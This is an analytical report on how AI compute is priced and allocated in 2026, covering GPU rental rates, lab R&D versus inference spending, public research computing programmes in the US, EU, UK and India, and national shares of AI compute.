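The changes are from Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, and the Blackwell prices are from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). An H200 computes no faster than an H100 but has more and faster memory. The much steeper rise in the H200's rental price suggests that customers are now paying mainly for memory.

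These prices are approximate, because providers use different terms and price trackers use different methods. The $2.74 for an H100 comes from an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price that week was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In December S&P Global Energy, which has long published reference prices for fuels, began publishing daily reference prices for renting four types of Nvidia chip.

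In late November SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, close to what the market was already charging. Some observers wondered whether the shortage was ending, but SpaceX may simply have been asking too much. New Street Research, quoted in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), also saw no collapse and said small customers were now paying about as much as large ones. Musk said that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large clusters suited to training, according to ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a shortage could well ease for small customers first.

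### What scarcity does to smaller companies

Price rises affect start-ups sooner than the largest developers, because fewer start-ups have contracts that fix their costs for years. Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses, learned in mid-2026 that its rent for B200s would rise about 94% when its contracts renewed in October. Buying 1,000 chips instead meant waiting 12 to 15 months, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026). Renting 1,000 B200s for a year costs $83 million at the late-November price. It would have cost $36 million at the $4.08 an hour that Tunguz (2026), a start-up investor, reported for Blackwell chips in April.

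Tunguz expects start-ups to compete on their access to infrastructure rather than on how quickly they improve their products. That seems right for companies that train or run their own models. Many other start-ups pay to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of renting chips, so they depend on suppliers that may limit their use or launch competing products. A lasting fall in rental prices for small clusters would help companies that train or run their own models most.

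### Questions for competition law

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing capacity to Anthropic, resell its models and develop competing ones. Amazon and Google have also invested in it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It also warned that they could restrict its compute or raise the price.

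The main worry is that a cloud company could favour its own models when it decides who gets new capacity. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Google, Microsoft and Amazon as they increasingly saw it as a competitor. But OpenAI was short of compute too, and Google rents from SpaceX, so a regulator would find it hard to tell discrimination from ordinary scarcity. Existing contracts protect Anthropic by committing all three companies to supply it until 2033 or later. The risk is greater for capacity it has not yet secured, and for the SpaceX chips.

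A cloud company that owns shares in Anthropic has less reason to compete hard against it, because it profits from Anthropic's success. The cloud company may also learn about Anthropic's plans from the orders it receives. But Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, according to thezvi. Their investments also give customers more choice, because they helped finance a competitor to Google's and Amazon's own models.

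Long contracts can shut out smaller buyers by reserving capacity years in advance, but they also help suppliers borrow the money to build it. Newer cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda have won large orders from Anthropic. To reduce its dependence on the big three cloud providers, Anthropic has also started leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that other companies run for it.

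In Epoch AI's central estimates, no developer had more than 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so none looked dominant. The case for intervention would be much stronger if OpenAI and Anthropic came to use 80% between them, even if they did so only by outbidding everyone else.

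## How do AI companies divide compute between research, training and customers?

OpenAI and Anthropic use more of their compute to develop models than to serve customers. At Anthropic, training, research and internal use took about two-thirds of the compute budget in the first half of 2026. The final training runs for released models seem to be a small part of development compute. At OpenAI in 2024, they accounted for about a tenth of R&D compute, which also covers experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

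### The split at each company

Few developers publish a split, so the figures come from leaks, press reports and stock-market filings:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At least 66% |
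| MiniMax | First three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending on press reports about documents that the company had shown investors that September. The reported figures, which include a projection for the last quarter, were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research spending $2 billion and total R&D spending $5 billion. Assuming three years would have raised the R&D total to $6 billion.

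Epoch AI says OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, but audited accounts suggest a larger share went to R&D. According to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for R&D and $6.0 billion towards its cost of revenue, the cost of serving customers. Together, the payments roughly equal OpenAI's reported cloud bill for the year, so most of the money was probably for compute.

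Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as OpenAI's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products, and in 2025 OpenAI didn't pay for that compute. Epoch AI estimates that counting it could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total and lower R&D's share from 64% to as little as 51%. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, so its figures already include that use.

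### What Anthropic's filing leaves out

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculated from Anthropic's prospectus that at most 27% went to serving paying customers, compared with 44% a year earlier. The 27% is an upper limit because Tom's Hardware counted all of Anthropic's cost of revenue as compute. Free access to Claude accounted for at most another 7%. The remaining $5.9 billion or more went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

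Spending on compute for paying customers rose 2.3-fold over the year, but its share fell because R&D spending grew about fivefold. Anthropic also could not meet customer demand, so the low share partly reflects rationing and could rise again as new data centres open.

Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of the $5.9 billion went to final training runs, to experiments or to employees using Claude. It runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The split can therefore change quickly without new construction.

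This split may have changed already. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, more than in the entire first half. About half of that paid for expensive short-term capacity. If Anthropic rented this capacity mainly to serve customers, their share of its compute spending will have risen by more than their share of its chips.

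### How much goes to final training runs?

The best comparison covers OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

For the Chinese companies, they took a year of R&D compute spending from the listing documents: $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai. They then estimated the training cost of every model released in a one-year window starting a quarter later, since companies pay for training some months before a release. The formula was:

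cost = total FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that ordinary training achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed (its utilisation) and that each chip costs $1.50 to $3 per hour. With middle values for both, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second needs 1.2 million chip-hours and costs $2.6 million. The extremes give $1.2 million and $5.6 million, so the resulting compute shares could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

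The cost of reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another, which could change the cost severalfold. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the R&D total still includes research on them.

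These are shares of spending. Final training runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle between jobs, while engineers work hard to keep them busy during a final run. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that took 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP.

If final training runs take a low share of the leader's spending, this suggests that followers could catch up cheaply, because most of the leader's money went on finding out what works. Followers should then need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern. According to Anthropic, it collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

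### Why the largest run still needs so much power

A final training run can use a small share of a company's yearly compute and still need several gigawatts, because it is concentrated in a few months. For example, a run that uses 10% of the year's compute in 100 days occupies about 37% of the company's chips during that time (10% × 365 ÷ 100).

That assumes a fleet of constant size. If the fleet quadruples during the year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, the same amount of computing would take about 65% of the chips if done in the first 100 days, or 24% if done in the last 100.

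Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents that year, so it had roughly 200,000 mid-year. The run therefore used between a fifth and a half of the fleet while it lasted. At the middle values of these estimates, it cost about $390 million, most of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in the period but only 6% of its compute bill for the year.

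If OpenAI met its 2030 target of 30 GW and used 37% of it for a single training run, the run would draw about 11 GW, within the 4 to 16 GW forecast for the largest run.

### Trading training for inference

Developers can often get answers of the same quality by using more compute for training and less for inference, or the reverse. For example, a smaller model trained on more data can match a larger one. Training the smaller model takes more compute, but it then needs less for each token it generates. Developers can also use less compute for training and let the model reason for longer, or have it generate many answers and keep the best.

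Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites estimates of how far developers can reduce training compute by using more for inference, or the reverse. Training on more data can cut inference compute by up to a factor of five, but takes about 16 times as much training compute. Where answers are easy to check, generating many of them can cut training compute by up to a factor of 1,000, but takes up to a million times as much inference compute. As a rough rule, a tenfold cut in either one requires somewhat more than a tenfold increase in the other.

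Epoch AI makes the simplifying assumption that training a model with ten times as much compute lets a company run an equally good model with a tenth as much. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running the model, a total of 101. Training with 10 units would cut running to 10, for a total of 20. Training with 100 would cut running to 1, but the total would return to 101. The total is therefore lowest when the company uses equal amounts of compute for training and running the model.

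The general result also covers cases where training and inference compute don't trade off equally. Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β lets a company divide inference compute by 10^α. Total compute is lowest when a tiny increase in training adds as much compute as it saves on inference, which happens when β × training = α × inference. Training's share is then α ÷ (α + β), which is 37% with the figures for extra data (β = 1.2, α = 0.7) and 67% with those for writing many answers (β = 3, α = 6). One side would get ten times as much compute as the other only if α and β differed by a factor of ten.

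The argument assumes that developers can still reduce the compute needed for inference by using more in training, and that they know how much customers will use each model. If they have run out of ways to make that trade, inference could take most of the compute. The calculation also ignores inference's greater need for fast memory and the falling price of compute, which favours spending later. Epoch AI expects these factors to change the numbers but leave training and inference roughly balanced.

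It is harder to say whether the result applies to spending on final training runs or on all R&D compute. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, nearly four times the cost of its final training runs but only about a third of what it spent on R&D compute. Experiments are part of the cost of a good model, but many of their lessons also apply to later models.

A fast-growing company develops models this year for next year's larger number of customers, so it also makes sense to compare its R&D compute spending with what it spends on serving customers a year later. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and paid Microsoft $6.0 billion to serve customers in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was spending at a rate of $4.8 billion a year to serve paying customers. In both cases the two amounts are closer than they are within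 a single year, though two cases could be a coincidence.

### Reinforcement learning and AI researchers

Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks. Generating these attempts is inference, but companies count it as R&D. The same goes for using one model to write training data for another.

More reinforcement learning can also raise the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that this training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well. The company has to pay for those outputs every time someone uses the model. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts for its o1 model that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

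That ratio is uncertain because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and training methods have probably improved since. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the cost of scoring about 27% fell roughly threefold in eight months of 2025, which is about fivefold a year. A given task soon becomes cheap, but customers who move on to harder tasks will keep needing long outputs.

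Research by AI agents makes the categories less clear still. When an agent designs an experiment or writes code for its own developer, it does the same kind of computing as it does for a customer. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, gives a possible split for the leading company in 2027:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research experiments | 35% |
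| Generating training data | 20% |
| Training runs | About 20% |
| Serving customers | About 20% |
| Running AI researchers | 5–10% |

In this scenario, only about 20% of the compute goes to serving customers. The share used to run finished models rises to 45–50% if it also includes generating data and running AI systems that do research, so "inference" could mean either figure.

### Forecasts of the split in 2030

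In most industry forecasts, inference dominates by 2030, while OpenAI plans to favour training. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts that inference will take more than half of all AI compute in 2030. The analyst firm Futurum (2026) forecasts 72% for inference and 28% for training, but only within spending on managed AI platforms, a much narrower market.

Forecasters disagree about the current split between training and inference. In its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, the property consultancy JLL describes training as the main source of AI demand in 2025 and expects inference to overtake it in perhaps 2027. But the IEA, as quoted in *The IEA Weighs in*, finds that AI's energy use has already shifted "decisively" to inference. Nobody has measured the split worldwide, so the starting point of these forecasts is uncertain.

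In early 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). Nearly $440 billion of that, or 66%, was for training, which probably includes research. By September, the company had raised its forecast for compute and infrastructure to about $856 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), but no split of the new total is public.

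OpenAI's plans and the industry forecasts can both be right, because the five largest developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they have 40% of the total and use 60% of their share for R&D, while everyone else uses 15% of theirs for R&D. Then R&D takes 33% of the world's AI compute and inference takes 67%. The 15% is a guess, but a low figure is plausible because other users run many recommender systems and already-trained open-weight models. If the leading developers gain a larger share of the world's compute, R&D's share could rise too.

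### What "power for AI training" can mean

Take a company with 10 GW of AI capacity that uses 65% of it for R&D. One final run takes 10% of the year's R&D compute and lasts 100 days. If power divides in the same way as spending, "power for AI training" could mean any of these:

| Meaning | Power |
|---|---|
| The final run, averaged over the year | 0.65 GW |
| The final run while it lasts | 2.4 GW |
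| All R&D | 6.5 GW |
| All of the company's AI data centres | 10 GW |

EPRI's forecast of 4 to 16 GW is for the power drawn during the final training run, while forecasts of the split between training and inference cover a whole year's compute or electricity. Inference could therefore use most of AI's electricity in 2030 even if the largest training run still needs several gigawatts for a few months.

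## How much compute do universities and public projects get?

Universities and public research programmes get a tiny share of the world's AI compute. The main public AI systems working in late 2026 total roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of what OpenAI had a year earlier. Governments have announced much larger systems for the end of the decade, but much of the money still needs approval, and commercial customers will probably use most of the capacity planned in Europe.

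### What is running in late 2026

| Programme | H100-equivalents | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | 1,900–3,800 | 2–5 MW |
| Lux, US Department of Energy | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| JUPITER, the EU's most powerful "AI factory" | 24,000 | 15–30 MW |
| UK AI Research Resource | About 6,000 | 5–6 MW |
| IndiaAI Mission, chips in use | About 7,400 | 9 MW |
| *For comparison: OpenAI, December 2025* | 1.74 million | 1,900 MW |

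NAIRR pools machines and credits from federal agencies, universities and companies. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts its capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second). That equals about 3,800 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit operations, or 1,900 if it is for 8-bit. The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). If they shared the capacity equally, each would get about four H100s even on the higher estimate.

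The Lux supercomputer opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026. Its peak speed is 20 exaFLOPS on 8-bit numbers, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Only about half of its computing time goes to public science, and the rest goes to the chipmaker AMD, which helped pay for the machine.

India's figure is the roughest, because its programme offers a mix of faster and slower chips and the estimate treats each chip in use as one H100.

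The table omits the EU's smaller AI factories, as well as general scientific supercomputers such as Frontier and El Capitan in the US. These supercomputers can also run AI, and counting them would raise the total considerably, but they are used for simulations too. Supercomputer rankings are a poor guide to AI capacity because they are based on 64-bit arithmetic. Lux came 14th in the November ranking with 0.22 exaFLOPS, about a ninetieth of its 8-bit speed.

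American states have started their own projects, mostly on a smaller scale. Utah's has 264 Nvidia H200 chips, according to the University of Utah. New York's Empire AI provides shared computing for universities in the state. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) provides for a public cloud called CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds it.

OpenAI's fleet grew by about 1.35 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or 3,700 a day. At that rate, it added the equivalent of the whole UK programme every two days.

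### What governments have promised

The largest public plan is the EU's. EuroHPC JU, the body that buys supercomputers for the EU and its member states, already oversees 19 AI factories, which offer free support to small firms, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). It now wants seven "gigafactories", for which EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set these minimum sizes and EU contributions:

| | Four medium sites, each | Three large sites, each | Total |
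|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Second phase, H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Second phase, IT power | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |

Even at full size, the seven sites together would have only 40% of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 had in December 2026. The public would get only part of that capacity, because private consortia will build and own the gigafactories and governments will buy time on them. The EU can pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment.

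Member states must at least match the EU's money, so the first phase provides at least €2 billion over five years. At an assumed €2 per H100-equivalent hour, that buys a billion hours, or about 23,000 H100-equivalents running continuously for five years. The public sector would therefore get roughly the equivalent of another JUPITER out of 220,000 H100-equivalents. It would get less if the contract's managed services cost more than the assumed price.

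Bids for the large sites were due on December 3, 2026. The deadline for the medium ones has moved to February 2027 to give member states time to settle their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Winners have up to 18 months from signing the contract to open their sites, so a site with a contract signed in spring 2027 could open as late as autumn 2028. The second phase depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

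The UK wants 420 exaFLOPS by 2030, twenty times what it has now, according to UKTN (2025). Computer Weekly gives the speed of Isambard-AI, the UK's main machine, as 21 exaFLOPS. That is twice an H100's normal speed per chip, so it is probably the speed when the chips can skip zeros. On the usual measure, the 2030 target is about 106,000 H100-equivalents. The programme had 5,448 Nvidia chips and 1,024 Intel chips in both July 2025 and April 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

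The US Department of Energy has promised a machine called Solstice with 100,000 Blackwell chips, or about 230,000 H100-equivalents (*Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*). A smaller machine, Equinox, has 10,000 chips and was due for delivery in 2026.

### What academic researchers have

A typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time, according to an April 2024 survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *$100K or 100 Days*). Most could keep those chips for days, and some for weeks. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. For 41%, the cluster could not run one job across several machines, which rules out training larger models.

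The sample is small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited through social media and academic chat groups, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But a larger study found the same median. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs. Published figures tend to be too low. Among surveyed authors whose answers could be compared with their papers, 46% said they had used more GPUs than the paper listed.

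Access is also uneven between institutions. In Australia, four institutions have about 74% of the GPUs that research institutions run themselves, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). One American college in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming GPUs.

Efficient training techniques can make up for some of the shortage. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues combined several of these techniques and estimated from test runs that four A100s could train it in 18 days, using about a third as many GPU-days. The same techniques can't make it feasible for academics to train a frontier model, which takes about a million times as much computation as the smallest language models they train.

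### What the shortage does to research

Academics have largely stopped building the biggest models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) identified which of 650 notable models were in the top quarter for compute in their time. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In machine-learning fields where papers mentioned compute-related terms more often, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell. Academics also turned to studying models that companies had released. The number of papers on Google's BERT language model at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

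It's less clear that a lack of compute makes academic work less influential. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers on language processing from 2020 to 2025. In the years to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capacity had 84–90% of the reported capacity but only 27–32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations, and adding GPU capacity to the statistical model hardly improved its predictions.

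In an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they took on. Together with the findings of Chen and colleagues, this is good evidence that researchers can do influential work with few chips. But the evidence can't include experiments that nobody tried for lack of compute, and Chen and colleagues studied only papers accepted at leading conferences.

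That gap is likely to matter most for safety research. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in large models, and interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, needs access to the model's parameters. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. Just loading it requires 13 GPUs with 80 GB each, three times what a typical academic can use.

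More compute doesn't give researchers access to the parameters of closed models. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) notes that a company's paid interface doesn't provide it either. Outside testers of frontier models also face compute costs, usage caps and short deadlines. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). These are testers' reports rather than measurements, and nobody has a good estimate of how much safety research the compute shortage prevents.

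### Ways of sharing out public compute

Campus clusters usually work as queues. Researchers submit jobs, often within a budget of credits or hours, and wait for chips to become free. Running jobs first come, first served avoids the need for a committee, but takes no account of how valuable each job is. It also favours small jobs, since a job that needs 64 chips may have to wait until all 64 are free. One respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues reported waits of two to three days, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines.

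Peer review is meant to pick the best science, but reviewers tend to reward a track record, so groups with experience and technical staff have an advantage over newcomers. NAIRR has applicants test their code in small start-up projects before they submit a full proposal, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*. This avoids wasting a large allocation on code that doesn't work.

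The EU will use quotas as well. Each government that pays for gigafactory time gets its own share, and the contracts also fix how much goes to different kinds of service. In the first phase, half of the time bought at medium sites is for ready-to-use AI services, aimed mainly at public administrations and small firms. Quotas protect users who would lose an open competition, but they can leave one group's hours unused while another group waits.

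India mostly subsidises time on commercial clouds. Users normally get 40% off, while start-ups building foundation models can get the full cost covered, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. The government advertises 65 rupees an hour, but this price applies to slower chips, according to the veda.ng website. An H100 costs at least 134 rupees an hour.

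Vouchers let users choose their hardware and spare the government from running a data centre, but they favour applicants who can pay the part of the price the voucher doesn't cover. A large supply of GPUs also doesn't guarantee much use. The Economic Times, cited by veda.ng, reported that cloud companies had committed 33,099 GPUs to the programme, which had assigned 12,638 of them, and that users were running 7,418.

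Selling computing time at the market price allocates it to whoever can pay most, which is seldom a university. Governments can instead reserve time for national priorities. The UK gives start-ups backed by its Sovereign AI fund up to a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. A million hours is about 2% of what the machine can supply in a year, so a few dozen awards of that size would use up a year's capacity. Reserving time for national priorities works well when officials choose the right fields, but it leaves less for research whose use nobody has foreseen.

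### Five thousand proposals for one programme

The Genesis Mission, a US programme to speed up science with AI, shows how far demand can exceed supply. It received more than 5,000 proposals in its first year and started 297 projects, or about one for every 17 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

Suppose the winners had only Lux to work with. The programme gets about half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. Each node has eight GPUs, so that is 14 million GPU-hours:

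- Shared among 297 projects, it gives each one about 47,000 GPU-hours, or five GPUs running all year.
- Shared among 5,000 projects, it gives each one 2,800 GPU-hours, or a third of a GPU.
- Given to ten projects, it provides each with 160 GPUs all year.

So accepting everyone would have left each team with less compute than an ordinary academic already has. Projects can also use other machines and computing from industry partners, and the awards include money, so not every applicant applied for the compute. Such stiff competition also takes a lot of applicants' time. If each proposal took one person two weeks, the unsuccessful ones took about 180 person-years of work.

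India's model-building programme was more selective still, choosing 12 start-ups from more than 500 proposals, or fewer than one in 40, according to PIB, the Indian government's press office. Yet most of the GPUs committed to the wider programme had no user. Many rejections can therefore result from strict selection as well as from a shortage of chips.

### Is public compute a good use of money?

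Supporters of public compute first argue that it would make science more independent. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text. Researchers credited its success to a particular training method, and it took about three years for more controlled experiments to show that the method deserved less credit. Companies have little reason to pay for such checks, or to build models for neglected tropical diseases or languages with few speakers. Besiroglu and colleagues would make those models priorities for public compute.

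Public machines also reduce dependence on a few firms. Academics can sometimes use company clusters through joint projects or internships, but may not be allowed to publish the results. Public machines still depend partly on American companies, since they run mostly on American chips. American cloud companies may even be major customers of the gigafactories.

Critics reply that public systems are too small to matter. Running for three months at 40% of peak speed, as assumed earlier for a frontier run, all of Isambard-AI could perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than GPT-4 took in 2023. The frontier run estimated for early 2026 was nearly 40 times larger than that. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents could manage a run about half the size of the 2026 one, but not before the end of the decade. This is a strong argument against trying to compete with frontier developers, but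 a much weaker one against building machines for testing models, studying their internals or training specialised ones, because that work needs hundreds or thousands of chips.

Public machines also become outdated quickly. Computing per watt improves 40% a year, so a five-year-old machine does less than a fifth of the work of a new one that draws the same power. The gigafactory contracts protect buyers only weakly against this, because they cap second-phase prices at the original price for the same amount of computing. If computing per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the fair price after three years would be 30% of the original. However, the rise in H100 rental prices suggests that old chips can stay useful for years.

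Much of the spending goes to chipmakers, which gives critics another reason to prefer grants. Grants would let researchers choose between chips, data and staff, and many in CSET's survey preferred this. However, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences* (2025) finds that commercial clouds suit short bursts of work but tend to be too expensive for leading research. In 2024, a machine with eight A100s cost under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years. Excluding electricity and staff, buying is cheaper if the machine is busy more than 31% of the time.

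It therefore makes the most sense to combine shared machines for steady demand with grants that also cover cloud time and paid access to models. For safety research, governments would also need to secure access to the models themselves.

### Compute donated by companies

Companies already provide a lot of the computing for public science. Industry partners have promised the Genesis Mission $2.5 billion in compute, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. That is over five times the $468 million a Senate committee recommended for the programme's work in fiscal 2027. NAIRR has more than 25 private partners, according to the National Science Foundation, which runs it.

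The headline value probably overstates what the gifts cost the companies, which can count model access at list price even though running the models costs them less. Credits are still valuable to researchers who would otherwise pay that price, and they arrive quickly. The Genesis Mission's platform lets approved teams choose a model and start without going through procurement, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.

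Researchers who win credits may still need their institution's permission to use them, an obstacle that *After the Award* (2026) calls an "authorization gap". Donors can also withdraw their support when compute gets scarcer, and a scientist who relies on a company's credits may hesitate to criticise its models. Donations are therefore a useful supplement, but they are poorly suited to be the main source of compute for research meant to check the donors' own claims.

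### Does commercial demand crowd out science?

The price rises of 2026 have hurt researchers who rent chips. A $1 million grant bought 245,000 hours on a Blackwell chip at April's price of $4.08 an hour, but only 105,000 hours on a B200 at the late-November price. Universities buying new machines face the same competition for chips, and memory costs several times what it did in 2025. Higher electricity prices matter less, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips.

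Higher chip prices mostly do not affect machines that are already running, and there is little direct evidence that scientific systems have been cancelled. Commercial demand has helped public projects in some cases. For example, AMD's investment let Oak Ridge open Lux a little over a year after the project was agreed.

Scientists who run simulations also worry that chipmakers design for AI. Many simulations need 64-bit precision, while AI companies want fast 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. Lux's peak speed is 63 times higher on 8-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones. The newest AI chips may therefore speed up a laboratory's climate or fusion simulations far less than the headline speed suggests, unless the laboratory can replace part of the simulation with an AI model.

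## How is compute divided between countries, and what do export controls change?

About three-quarters of the world's new AI compute goes to the United States and a tenth to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. US export controls are a major reason China's share is so small. They have probably delayed Chinese models by months rather than years, and China's own chipmakers are unlikely to make up the shortage before 2030.

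### Shares by country

Researchers estimate national shares either from trade records or from lists of data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data and finds that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that cites the same data, reports that the US share rose from 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but these were less powerful on average.

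Xie and colleagues worked from disclosed sites and construction plans. In their projection for 2030, the US, China and the UK have 81% of AI data-centre capacity, and the ten largest countries have 93%. All the countries outside the top ten would share about 3.4 GW, twice the capacity of Colossus 2. A count of known chip clusters, cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, gives China a larger share:

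| Estimate | US | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI compute, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Known chip clusters | 75% | 14–15% | EU under 5% |
| AI data-centre capacity in 2030, from disclosed plans | 73% | 5% | UK 3% |

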